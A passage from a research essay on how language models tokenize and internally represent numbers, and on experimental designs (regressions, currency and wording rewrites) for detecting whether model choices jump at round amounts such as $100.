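All three are still in use. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, inspected published vocabularies and found that Mistral's models, Google's Gemma models up to Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen models up to Qwen2.5 use one token per digit. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, report the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

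*Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) reports that GPT-4o groups digits from the left, and *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports the same for Llama 3.1. *Motif 3* (2026) gives a similar rule for a newer model. OpenAI's recent open-weight models also have a token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Trinity Large instead groups digits from the right, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse's findings as the reason.

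Anthropic doesn't publish its current tokenizer, so outsiders have to infer how it splits numerals. Buckley (2024) asked Claude 3 to copy "1000" with a limit on reply length. The model wrote "1" when limited to two tokens and "1000" when limited to three. An unseen token apparently came first, followed by "1" and "000", which means the digits were grouped from the right. Desyatirikov (2026) found in *Watermark Claims Under Test* that token counts for newer Claude models also fit groups of three digits. Counts alone can't show the direction of grouping, because a seven-digit numeral makes three tokens either way.

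In a model that groups digits in threes, every whole number up to 999 is a single token, and the token count first rises at 1,000. In a model with one token per digit, the count rises at 10, 100 and 1,000. The refusals at powers of ten in the waiting-room experiment were clearest in DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. Mixtral comes from Mistral, whose models use one token per digit. Baeumel and colleagues list Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, among the models with multi-digit tokens. A rise in token count therefore can't be the shared cause of these models' refusals at €10 and €100.

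### What splitting does to arithmetic

The best-known effect of splitting numerals into tokens is on addition. Singh and Strouse asked the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add pairs of numbers with seven to nine digits. These models normally group digits from the left, but commas in the usual places force them to group from the right. With commas, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

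Other separators, such as a space or a # sign, worked about as well as commas. Separators that still grouped the digits from the left didn't help. The gain therefore came mainly from the change in grouping, not from familiar punctuation or the extra computation that added tokens allow.

One of their examples shows why the grouping matters:

8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536

Splitting 8302080 and 3529456 into tokens of up to three digits from the left gives 830 · 208 · 0 and 352 · 945 · 6, and their sum becomes 118 · 315 · 36. The first token of each addend is in units of ten thousand, but the first token of the answer is in units of a hundred thousand. Splitting from the right lines up the tokens, so 8 · 302 · 080 plus 3 · 529 · 456 gives 11 · 831 · 536. When the numbers were written without commas and the answer was longer than both addends, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of the problems right. In nearly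 all its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong.

Commas made less difference in some later models. In Buckley's 2024 tests, they raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 50.3% to 97%, but GPT-4o's only from 94% to 98.3%. How a tokenizer handles digits still seems to matter for new models. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained models that differed only in their tokenizers and found that measures of digit handling correlated with task accuracy.

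These results come from addition, where a model has to write a number, so they don't carry over directly to choices such as accepting or refusing an offer. Baeumel and colleagues separated the effects of reading and writing numbers by training small models to add three-digit numbers. Some models read each number as one token and wrote the answer digit by digit, and others did the reverse. Training went better when the models wrote single digits, largely regardless of how they read the problem.

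The way models read numbers also seems to have made some difference. Among the most accurate models that wrote the whole answer as one token, those that read numbers as single digits solved 98.9% of the problems, while those that read each number whole solved 85.3%. Splitting numbers could therefore affect a yes-or-no answer, but the addition results don't show how much.

A numeral's format can also matter even when it is split into tokens at the same places. Reddy and colleagues compared numbers written like 922,436.38 with those written like 922.436,38, as in much of continental Europe. GPT-4o splits both at the same places. Across the models in their regression, the European form cut the odds of a correct calculation to about a tenth, after accounting for the number of tokens per digit. They suggest that models mostly see groups of digits separated by full stops in other contexts, such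 as IP addresses.

### Numbers as separate digits

A single token for 375 doesn't represent the digits 3, 7 and 5 separately, but a model can learn them from how people use the number. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found signs of this in the mistakes Llama 3 8B makes when adding seven numbers. Most of its wrong sums were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, such as 823 or 633 instead of 833. A model working from a rough estimate of the total would more often write nearby numbers such as 831 or 834.

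They then trained a probe for each digit of a number. The probe maps a hidden state to a point on a circle, where the digit d belongs at

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)).

On this circle 9 lies next to 0, as on a mileage counter. The probes got every digit right about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B for numbers left out of their training. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, while Mistral has one per digit, so a model can represent a number by its digits even when its tokenizer doesn't split the numeral.

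Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses these digits. They moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should shift it by 5 and turn 375 into 325, for example. When then prompted for the number plus zero, Llama wrote the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. The digits therefore affect the output, but the model probably also stores the number in other ways. A logarithmic number line could be one of them, since a hidden state has thousands of entries and can hold both the digits and the line.

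Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, similarly found that models with multi-digit tokens process hundreds, tens and units along separate pathways.

If a model represented numbers only by their digits, some steps between neighbouring numbers would still be longer than others. The next table shows the distances calculated from Levy and Geva's circles alone, with a missing leading digit counted as 0.

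| Step | Digits that change | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9, or 10 to 11 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 9 to 10, or 19 to 20 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 99 to 100, or 199 to 200 | 3 | 1.07 |

The step from 9 to 10 is longer than the step from 8 to 9, but no longer than the step from 19 to 20. If a model has a special gap where a number gains a digit, these circles can't explain all of it.

### A gap where numbers gain a digit

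People tell two speech sounds apart more easily when they belong to different categories, such as "b" and "p", than when they differ by the same amount within one category. Psychologists call this *categorical perception*. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for an equivalent in six open models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters.

Cacioli put the numbers from 4 to 20, and thirteen numbers from 70 to 130, into sentences such as "Approximately 12 cases were observed". The study then ranked all pairs of numbers by the distance between their hidden states, the same method that had shown log compression, and compared two formulas with that ranking. One was the logarithmic distance alone. The other added a fixed boost for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary:

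distance = |ln x − ln y| + 1 if the pair crosses the boundary.

The logarithmic part gives a distance of 0.118 between 8 and 9 and 0.105 between 9 and 10. With the boost, 9 and 10 are 1.105 apart, further than 4 and 9 at 0.811. The test uses only the order of the pairs by distance, so it can detect a gap but can't measure its width. A boost of 1 ranks every pair that crosses 10 above every pair that doesn't, and so would any boost larger than about 0.71.

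The formula with the boost fitted better than the logarithm alone at every layer in the main test, which covered about half of each model's layers. The advantage in the table is the average gain in rank correlation. The third column shows how much more of the variation in distance a regression explained when crossing 10 was added to the logarithm.

| Model | Advantage at 10 | Variation added at 10 | Advantage at 100 | Advantage at 150 |
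|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.023 | 5.0% | 0.319 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.032 | 6.7% | 0.305 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.035 | 7.9% | 0.162 | 0.012 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.060 | 14.5% | 0.268 | 0.042 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.063 | 17.4% | 0.279 | 0.016 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 26.7% | 0.476 | 0.012 |

The step from 9 to 10 was also 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between other neighbouring numbers. A logarithmic scale predicts a ratio of 1.05, and the digit circles alone predict about 1.4. Separate digits could therefore explain the low end of this range but not the high end.

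Only six of the 66 pairs that cross the boundary include the number 10, so the gap doesn't come from 10 alone. Numbers such as 11 and 13 probably also lie unusually far from 7 and 8, given how consistently the boost improves the fit.

#### Is the gap larger at 100?

Cacioli reports that the advantage was 3.9 to 12.7 times as large at 100 as at 10, although the averages in the table imply 4.4 to 13.9. Both ranges exaggerate the difference between the two gaps. From 4 to 20, the logarithm alone already had a peak correlation of 0.60 to 0.93 with the models' distances, which left little room for improvement. The numbers from 70 to 130 span less than a doubling, so their logarithms differ much less, and the logarithm alone had a peak correlation of only 0.14 to 0.44. The same gap could therefore produce a much larger advantage there.

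#### Controls

Cacioli repeated the test with false boundaries at 15 and 150. A boost at 15 made the fit worse in all six models, and one at 150 improved it only slightly. A general clumping of numbers therefore doesn't explain the results.

These controls don't fully separate the extra digit from other changes, because 10 and 100 are also rounder than 15 and 150, and the first digit changes from 99 to 100 but not from 149 to 150. Boundaries at 20 and 200 would be better controls, because both numbers are round and the first digit changes there, but the numeral doesn't get longer.

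Another control used temperatures from −20 to 100°C, with a boundary between cold and hot at about 22°C. The boost worsened the average fit in every model, so a familiar distinction in meaning doesn't always produce a gap. But people disagree about where hot begins, as Cacioli acknowledges. The range also crossed 0 and 10, and gaps there could have hidden a smaller one at 22.

Cacioli also replaced the numbers with seventeen invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". When the prompt gave no order, the words showed no consistent gap. When it listed them in order, adding a boost at the position corresponding to 10 improved the fit by 0.004 to 0.017. This was a small fraction of the improvement for real numbers in most models, but about half of it in Qwen and the tuned Llama. Since nothing about the invented words marks a boundary at that position, up to half of these two models' small improvement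 at 10 may have nothing to do with numerals.

### The Llama exception

Llama 3 encodes 9, 10, 99 and 100 as one token each, but it still shows a gap between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100. The gap therefore doesn't require a change in token count, although the other models in the study do need an extra token at each boundary.

Cacioli concludes that the extra token still strengthens the jump. This fits the results at 10, where the two Llama models have the smallest advantages, but not those at 100, where they have the second- and third-largest even though their token count stays the same. The models also differ in size, training text and design, so comparing six of them can't isolate the effect of the tokenizer. A clean test would be to train the same model twice with different rules for splitting numerals.

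Cacioli also suggests that the longer string of characters is enough to produce the gap. For this to explain Llama's gap, the model must also have learned from text that the numerals 10 to 99 have something in common, because its input doesn't show how many characters a numeral has. It receives an arbitrary code number for each token, 24 for "9" and 605 for "10". The base model has the gap too, so Llama learned this before its training as an assistant.

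The jump in representation at 10 may come from writers' habit of spelling out the numbers from 1 to 9 and using numerals from 10 upwards. That habit can't explain the jump at 100, where writers make no such switch. Levy and Geva found that language models represent each digit of a number separately. A model that does this could also represent whether a number has a tens or hundreds digit, which might explain both jumps.

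### From a gap to a choice

In Cacioli's task closest to a choice, a model had to say which of two numbers was larger. Four of the six models were right at least 99.9% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't show any effect of the boundary. The study instead used the difference between the scores of the two possible answers. In five of the six models, this difference was larger for pairs that crossed the boundary than for other pairs with the same ratio. The exception was Phi, even though the boost had improved the fit most in that model.

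In the tuned Llama model, the average score difference was 8.39 for pairs that crossed the boundary and 7.77 for the others. At a temperature of 1, these differences correspond to choosing the higher-scoring answer 99.98% and 99.96% of the time, a gap too small to notice by counting answers.

The same extra 0.62 could create a small step near a switch point. In the earlier smooth curve, acceptance rises from 30% at €9 to 50% at €10. If every offer from €10 upwards gained 0.62, acceptance at €10 would be 65%. This is only an illustration, because the score for calling 12 larger than 7 isn't a score for accepting €12. Cacioli also found clear extra confidence only for pairs that were further apart, and no significant difference at the smallest ratios, which include 9 and 10.

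A gap in the hidden states doesn't guarantee that a model can report it. When asked whether a number had one digit or two, Gemma switched sharply at 10 and Qwen at 11 or 12. The tuned Llama, Mistral and Phi models never switched. If the gap doesn't produce a switch in answers about digits, there is little reason to assume it produces one in decisions about money.

#### Pushing a number across the boundary

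To test whether the gap affects answers, Cacioli pushed the hidden states of the tuned Llama model along the direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest. The table shows how much the strongest push changed the model's confidence in the comparison task, alongside the effect of equally large pushes in random directions.

| Layer | Change in confidence | Multiple of the effect of a random push |
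|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.621 | 70 |
| 8 | −0.242 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 12 |

The push had most of its effect at early layers and very little at layer 23, near the point where the formula with the boost fits best. Cacioli's earlier study of magnitude found a similar pattern in the same model. This may be because the relevant information has already been copied from the numeral to the place where the answer forms by the later layers, so changing the numeral there has little effect on the answer.

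The change of sign between layers 5 and 8 is harder to interpret. If the direction simply meant "ten or more", we might expect a push along it to have a similar effect at neighbouring depths. The direction is also based on only seventeen numbers, which, as in the study of magnitude, is too few to rule out other directions that fit.

#### A small check in the pain game

None of these tests involved a choice between things of value. The earlier game with stated pain offers a rough check, because the pain rating gains a digit from 9 to 10. Llama 3.1 405B is the useful case because it was still near the middle of its choice curve at those levels. It accepted the pain in 64% of runs at level 9 and 68% at level 10.

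A shift of 2 in the score gap, the size of the step in the earlier example, would have moved 64% to about 93% or 19%. The results make a shift that large very unlikely, but with only 50 runs per level, they can't rule out one as small as 0.62. The model is also about fifty times the size of the Llama model in Cacioli's study, and 10 was both the top of the scale and a longer numeral.

### Why the gap doesn't explain notches

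The gap separates all the numbers below 10 from all the two-digit numbers in the study, so any effect on decisions should persist across the two-digit numbers rather than appear only around 10.

The wording of the offers gives another reason to doubt that the gap causes the refusals at €10. The models in the waiting-room experiment process text from left to right, so the hidden state at the numeral "10" is identical in "10 euros and 0 cents" and "10 euros and 96 cents", as long as the prompts are the same up to that point. If a model refuses only the first offer, the cause must arise later, where the model reads the cents.

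A gap in representation at 1,000 could in principle contribute to the refusals at €1,000, the largest offer. Llama also starts splitting numerals into two tokens at 1,000. But Cacioli tested no numbers that large, and if an extra digit generally lowered acceptance, acceptance should also have dropped above €10 and €100.

Separate digits are more likely to explain notches than the gap is, because a model could react to a final 0, much as it could to the repeating waves described earlier. A model that refused €10 for this reason would tend to refuse €20 and €30 too, unless it had learned something specific about powers of ten. Levy and Geva show that the digits are available inside the model, but they tested only arithmetic and comparisons.

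Cacioli's intervention could be adapted to test directly whether the gap in representation affects the choice. An experimenter would give an open model offers from €8 to €12, paired with an inconvenience chosen so that the model starts accepting near those amounts, and shift the numeral's representation across the boundary at 10 in an early layer. If acceptance at €9 then moved towards the rate at €10, while random shifts of the same size had no effect, that would show that the gap has some influence on the choice. The experimenter could run a similar test on a single digit by changing the final 0 of a refused €10 or €100 offer and checking whether the model then accepts it.

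## Separating the amount from the numeral, with prices as the example

Shoppers give the best-documented example of people reacting to how an amount is written. When a price rises from $4.99 to $5.00, it goes up by one cent, but its first digit changes. Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *More Than a Penny’s Worth*, analysed sales of 3,500 products at 25 US chains and estimated that shoppers respond to a one-cent increase from a price ending in 99 as if it were an increase of more than 20 cents. Economists call this *left-digit bias*.

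A simple way to describe the bias is to suppose that shoppers count the dollars in full but discount the cents:

perceived price = dollars + (1 − θ) · cents.

With a left-digit bias of θ = 0.2, a price of $4.99 feels like $4.79 and a price of $5.00 feels like $5.00, so the one-cent increase feels like 21 cents. Demand therefore falls slowly within each dollar, then drops at the next whole dollar and doesn't recover at higher prices. This makes left-digit bias a poor explanation for models that refuse €10 but accept a slightly larger amount. The bias also works in the wrong direction, since it should make a reward of €10.00 look much better than one of €9.99.

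Patel (2026), in *Left-Digit Bias*, argues that shoppers may read the price correctly and still stop buying at a whole dollar. In this model, each shopper has a limit T, always a whole-dollar amount or infinite, and ignores anything that costs T or more. A shopper who values the product at V buys it only if

price < min(T, V).

Someone with a limit of $5 stops buying at $5 even if the product is worth $9 to them. The drop in demand at $5 shows how many shoppers have a $5 limit that is below what the product is worth to them, but not how far below. Likewise, if a model's choice flips at $100, that price may be below the model's valuation, and the flip doesn't show by how much.

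A sales tax can separate the amount a shopper pays from the numeral on the price tag, because it raises the amount without changing the tag. In an experiment that Patel reanalysed, people stated the highest tag price they would pay with and without tax. Those whose limit was a whole-dollar amount lowered it by only about 27% as much as a fully rational shopper would have. For people with other limits, the figure was 25%. The weak response fits a limit tied to the tag, but it isn't specific to whole dollars.

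### Shopping experiments with language models

No published experiment seems to directly test just-below prices on language models, for example by offering a product at $4.99 in one prompt and $5.00 in another. The closest is probably *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026). The researchers showed models two products with the same price, ratings and specifications, and added a sales line such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of them. They then raised that product's price by up to 26% to find the premium at which models chose it half the time.

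Six kinds of sales line each won a product at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price premium that brought its share down to 50% ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Buecheler and colleagues first raised the price by 2%, and they estimated the 50% point by drawing a straight line between neighbouring price levels. The 1.6% premium therefore means that the product's share fell from at least 95% to just under 40% at the first increase.

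That increase also took the price of some products past a round number. The cheapest headphones went from $59.99 to about $61.19, and the most expensive from $199.99 to about $203.99. Left-digit bias could have contributed to the sudden fall, but the fall can be explained without it, because a model choosing between near-identical products has good reason to take the cheaper one. Starting at $62.99 would keep the price in the sixties after the first increase and show whether the fall becomes smaller.

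Other shopping experiments confirm that models respond to prices, but don't show whether they respond to the amount or the digits. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), 13 of 17 models significantly preferred cheaper products. The preference largely disappeared when the products had matching prices and ratings, which suggests that the models were reacting to the prices rather than to something correlated with them. But matching two prices removes the difference in digits as well as in cost.

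### Hotel prices and a cliff near $200

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) examined how models' choices change with price. In each of 3,600 tasks, a model chose among two or three hotels for a night in New York. The hotels differed in price, star rating, review score and other details. All 179 hotels were real, with prices from $45 to $1,650, and each hotel's price varied at random within its listed range. Kireyev tested 28 models from eight developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and open-weight models with fewer than a billion parameters. All ran at temperature zero, with the hotels presented in two different orders.

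Five models nearly always picked the first hotel, and two others hardly responded to price. For the remaining 21, Kireyev compared three descriptions of how price affects the score of a hotel:

- In the linear form, β · price, every extra dollar has the same effect.
- In the logarithmic form, β · ln(price), every equal percentage increase has the same effect.
- The free form sorts prices into ten equally large groups and estimates a separate effect for each, so it can show a cliff or a bump.

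The linear form fitted better for ten models and the logarithmic form for ten, with one tie. The models that responded most strongly to price, such as GPT-5.4, tended to respond linearly. A logarithmic number line in a model's hidden states is therefore not enough to predict how the model will respond to prices.

The strength of the response varied even more than its shape. In the logarithmic form, β was −7.02 for GPT-5.4 and −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. A 10% discount would roughly double the odds that GPT-5.4 picks a hotel, but would raise the odds by only about 4% for the Qwen model.

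Price didn't affect the choices of two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, up to about $200, but above that they increasingly avoided more expensive hotels. We can't tell whether the change happens at exactly $200, a round number, because the results are averages for the ten price groups. A sudden drop at $200, a sudden drop at $187 and a steady decline from $180 to $220 could all look much the same in those averages. A dip at $200 alone wouldn't be visible in its group's average.

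Kireyev has released the models' answers, so others could look for a step at $200 without running new prompts. A notch would be harder to find. The two-option tasks contain 3,600 prices, or about 360 in each group. If the group around $200 covered 40 whole-dollar prices, each would appear only about nine times.

The free form also revealed a bump in preference at low prices in several models. GPT-5.4 Nano, for example, preferred hotels in the second-cheapest group to those in the cheapest, other things being equal. Kireyev suggests that the model takes a very low price as a sign of poor quality.

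### What the continuity and irrelevance tests measure

Two tests in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments seem relevant to sudden jumps. The continuity test follows a model's preference as one portfolio gradually improves. As noted earlier, it can't rule out a step or a notch. It can also fail a smooth curve. Buchanan and Foster trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to be almost indifferent to risk, and it scored 0.933 on the test because in two cases its score gap changed steadily but never reached zero.

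Their training method contains a better measure of jumps. For three neighbouring points with score gaps g₁, g₂ and g₃, it calculates

g₃ − 2g₂ + g₁

and penalises large values. The result is close to zero on a smooth curve with closely spaced points. A step of size c gives c just before the jump and −c just after it, while a notch of size d gives d, −2d and d at three successive points. Anyone who can read a model's scores could use this to search for jumps without deciding in advance where they should be.

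The irrelevance test asks whether adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, changes the odds between the original two. If D is the change in the logarithm of those odds, the score is

2 / (1 + exp(|D|)),

which is 1 when nothing changes. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Converted back, these averages correspond to changes of roughly 2.7 and 0.16. Starting from an even choice, a change of 2.7 would move the probability to about 94% or 6%, and a change of 0.16 only to 54% or 46%.

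Gemma's low score partly reflects its steep choice curve. Dividing the change in each model's choices by its estimated response to one percentage point of expected return gives about 1.8 points for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama. By this rough measure, the extra portfolio affected Llama's valuation more than Gemma's, although Llama's choices changed less.

The third portfolio also adds two numbers to the prompt, its return and its risk, which could act as anchors. The test can't separate anchoring from the effect of having a third option. An experimenter could separate them by offering only two portfolios and mentioning the same two numbers in an unrelated sentence.

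### A regression around $100

A direct check for a jump at $100 needs offers on both sides of it and at the amount itself. Suppose that a model can accept x dollars for an inconvenience, and that P is the probability that it does. The following regression separates a smooth response from a step and a notch:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b · ln(x/100) + c · S + d · N.

S is 1 for offers of at least $100 and 0 for smaller ones. N is 1 only for an offer of exactly $100. The coefficient b measures the smooth response, c the step and d the notch. The constant a is the score gap at $100 due to the smooth curve alone. Without it, the regression would force the smooth curve to cross 50% at exactly $100, and a model with a different switch point could appear to have a step.

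The table shows acceptance rates for a = 0, b = 4, c = 2 and d = −3.

| Offer | $90 | $95 | $99 | $100 | $101 | $105 | $110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth response only | 40% | 45% | 49% | 50% | 51% | 55% | 59% |
| With the step | 40% | 45% | 49% | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| With the notch | 40% | 45% | 49% | 5% | 51% | 55% | 59% |
| With both | 40% | 45% | 49% | 27% | 88% | 90% | 92% |

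With both effects, the rate falls from 49% at $99 to 27% at $100, then rises to 88% at $101. An experimenter who compared only $99 and $100 would conclude that the larger offer lowers the rate.

#### How many runs it takes

If a model's true acceptance rate is P, the standard error of the rate measured in n independent runs is

√(P(1 − P) / n).

At a rate of 50%, the standard error is about 22 percentage points with five runs and 5 points with a hundred. The standard error of a difference between two rates is larger. For the 22-point drop from 49% to 27%, it is about 30 points with five runs at each amount and about 7 points with a hundred. Five runs would therefore give almost no evidence about this drop, but a hundred would show it clearly.

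Small samples also cause a problem for the regression. If a model's true acceptance rate at $101 is 88%, it will accept all five offers at that price more than half the time. The observed odds of acceptance are then infinite, and the estimate of the step can become very unstable.

Published experiments mostly fall between these extremes. Buchanan and Foster generally asked closed models each question 20 to 50 times, which gives a standard error of 7 to 11 percentage points at a choice rate of 50%. Buecheler and colleagues collected 144 choices at each price level but spread them over six pairs of products, so the data are less informative about a jump at a particular price.

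Buchanan and Foster recommend two rounds of questions. The first covers a wide range to find roughly where a model is indifferent, and the second concentrates on that region, where each answer is most informative. To study $100, the experimenter would adjust the inconvenience until the model's switch point was close to $100.

#### Checks on the regression itself

A wide range of offers can produce a false step if the smooth part of the formula has the wrong shape. This is a real possibility, because a straight line fitted half of the price-sensitive models in PriceBench at least as well as a logarithm did. The two shapes hardly differ between $90 and $110. With b = 4, an increase from $100 to $110 adds 0.38 to the score gap on the logarithmic curve and 0.40 on the straight line with the same slope at $100.

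The experimenter should also fit the same terms at amounts where no jump is expected, such as $93 or $107. If similar steps appear there, the step at $100 isn't special. As with the hidden-state tests, repeating the test around $200 would help separate the effect of roundness from that of the numeral's length.

### Writing the same amount differently

A step or notch at $100 could still come from the money's value, the digits or the roundness of the number. Rewriting the offers can help separate these causes. The table shows where a jump at $100 should appear in each version, using an exchange rate of 7.80 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar.

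| Form of the offer | Cause is the worth of $100 | Cause is the numeral 100 | Cause is any power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollars | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Words | one hundred dollars | no jump | one hundred dollars |
| US cents | 10,000 cents | 100 cents, worth $1 | 10,000 cents, among others |
| Hong Kong dollars | HK$780 | HK$100, worth $12.82 | HK$1,000, worth $128.21, among others |
| US dollars minus a 20% fee | $125 before the fee | $100 before the fee | $100 before the fee |

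Converting prices to a currency with an exchange rate that isn't a round number separates the amount from the numeral better than changing dollars to cents, because it moves the round numbers to different amounts. Changing dollars to cents multiplies by 100, which turns every power of ten into another power of ten. $100 becomes 10,000 cents, which is still round and still the point where the number gains a digit.

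The fee does the opposite of the rest. Like the sales tax in Patel's analysis, it changes what the offer is worth but not the numeral. A model that responds to the offer's worth should switch at a higher stated amount, while one that responds to "100" should still switch at $100.

Writing "$100.00" is a smaller change. The amount and its first three digits stay the same, but the numeral is longer and the tokens differ. Every other offer also needs two decimal places ("$99.00", "$101.00"), because otherwise the zeros would appear only at the round amount, much like the "0 cents" in the waiting-room experiment.

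Researchers can also shift every offer by 50 cents, to $98.50, $99.50, $100.50 and so on. A notch at exactly $100 should then disappear because no offer equals $100, but a step should remain between $99.50 and $100.50. This is a useful check on results that depend on a single amount.

None of these versions rules out an anchor. If the prompt also mentions an irrelevant $100 taxi fare, changing the fare to $130 would show whether the jump moves with it.

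### A change of currency in practice

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of conversion with Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models chose between pairs of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel, and the researchers estimated how much each model would pay for features such as a harbour view. The five room prices ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 in steps of HK$400. The researchers converted them at US$0.13 per Hong Kong dollar, which gave US$208, $260, $312, $364 and $416.

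Most valuations stayed similar after the currency conversion, though GPT-4o's valuation of access to the hotel club became more extreme and Llama preferred lower floors in one run. If the models had ignored the currency and given each unit of price the same weight as before, a difference of 400 Hong Kong dollars would have counted as only 52. Their valuations, converted back to Hong Kong dollars, would then have been nearly eight times as high.

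But the models could give stable answers without using the exchange rate. A model with a logarithmic price response compares ratios, and the ratio of HK$2,000 to HK$1,600 is the same as that of $260 to $208. This makes choosing between two prices in the same currency an easy test. An offer of money for an hour's wait is a harder one, because the prompt gives no price for the hour and a stable answer depends on what the currency is worth. The hotel experiment also used only five prices, all far apart, so it couldn't detect a jump at a particular figure.

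### When conversion changes the offer

Converting an offer to Hong Kong dollars may preserve its market value, but it also suggests that the user lives in Hong Kong. This matters because some models' prices for an hour's wait depended strongly on average income in the user's country. Every version of the prompt should therefore state where the user lives. It could also state the exchange rate, so that the result doesn't depend on the model's recall of it, but the rate might itself act as an anchor.

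Unusual ways of writing an amount can also sound suspicious or playful. Few people would offer "10,000 cents" for a favour, and a model might refuse because the phrase resembles a trick. Buecheler and colleagues cite evidence that changing a price can also change what a model assumes about details missing from the prompt, such as competitors' prices.

Changing the wording of a prompt can have large effects even when every price stays the same. Reusens and colleagues found that Llama's valuation of club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864 when they removed the description of the club's breakfast and cocktails. When Buchanan and Foster presented their portfolios in a compact list, the estimated risk aversion of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002. In Kireyev's experiment, Phi-4 Mini stopped responding to price when the hotel details appeared as structured data. These three models may be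 unusually sensitive, since other models changed much less.

The experimenter can partly guard against this problem by fitting the regression separately to each version of the offers, with its own a and b, and comparing only the steps and notches. A general bias against offers in cents would lower acceptance at every amount and so change a. A wording that makes the model less sensitive to money would change b. Neither should create or remove a notch at one amount, as long as the model's switch point stays close enough to that amount for the notch to be visible. If the general shift moves acceptance close to 0% or 100%, the experimenter needs to adjust the inconvenience before comparing the versions.

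A change in meaning that affects only one amount would still be a problem. If "one hundred dollars" sounds like a figure of speech and "ninety-nine dollars" doesn't, the regression would show a notch unrelated to the numeral 100. Testing several rewritings is therefore better than testing one. A notch that appeared at the same value in words, in Hong Kong dollars and after a fee would be hard to attribute to any single phrase, while a notch that appeared only with the digits "100" would suggest that the numeral caused it.
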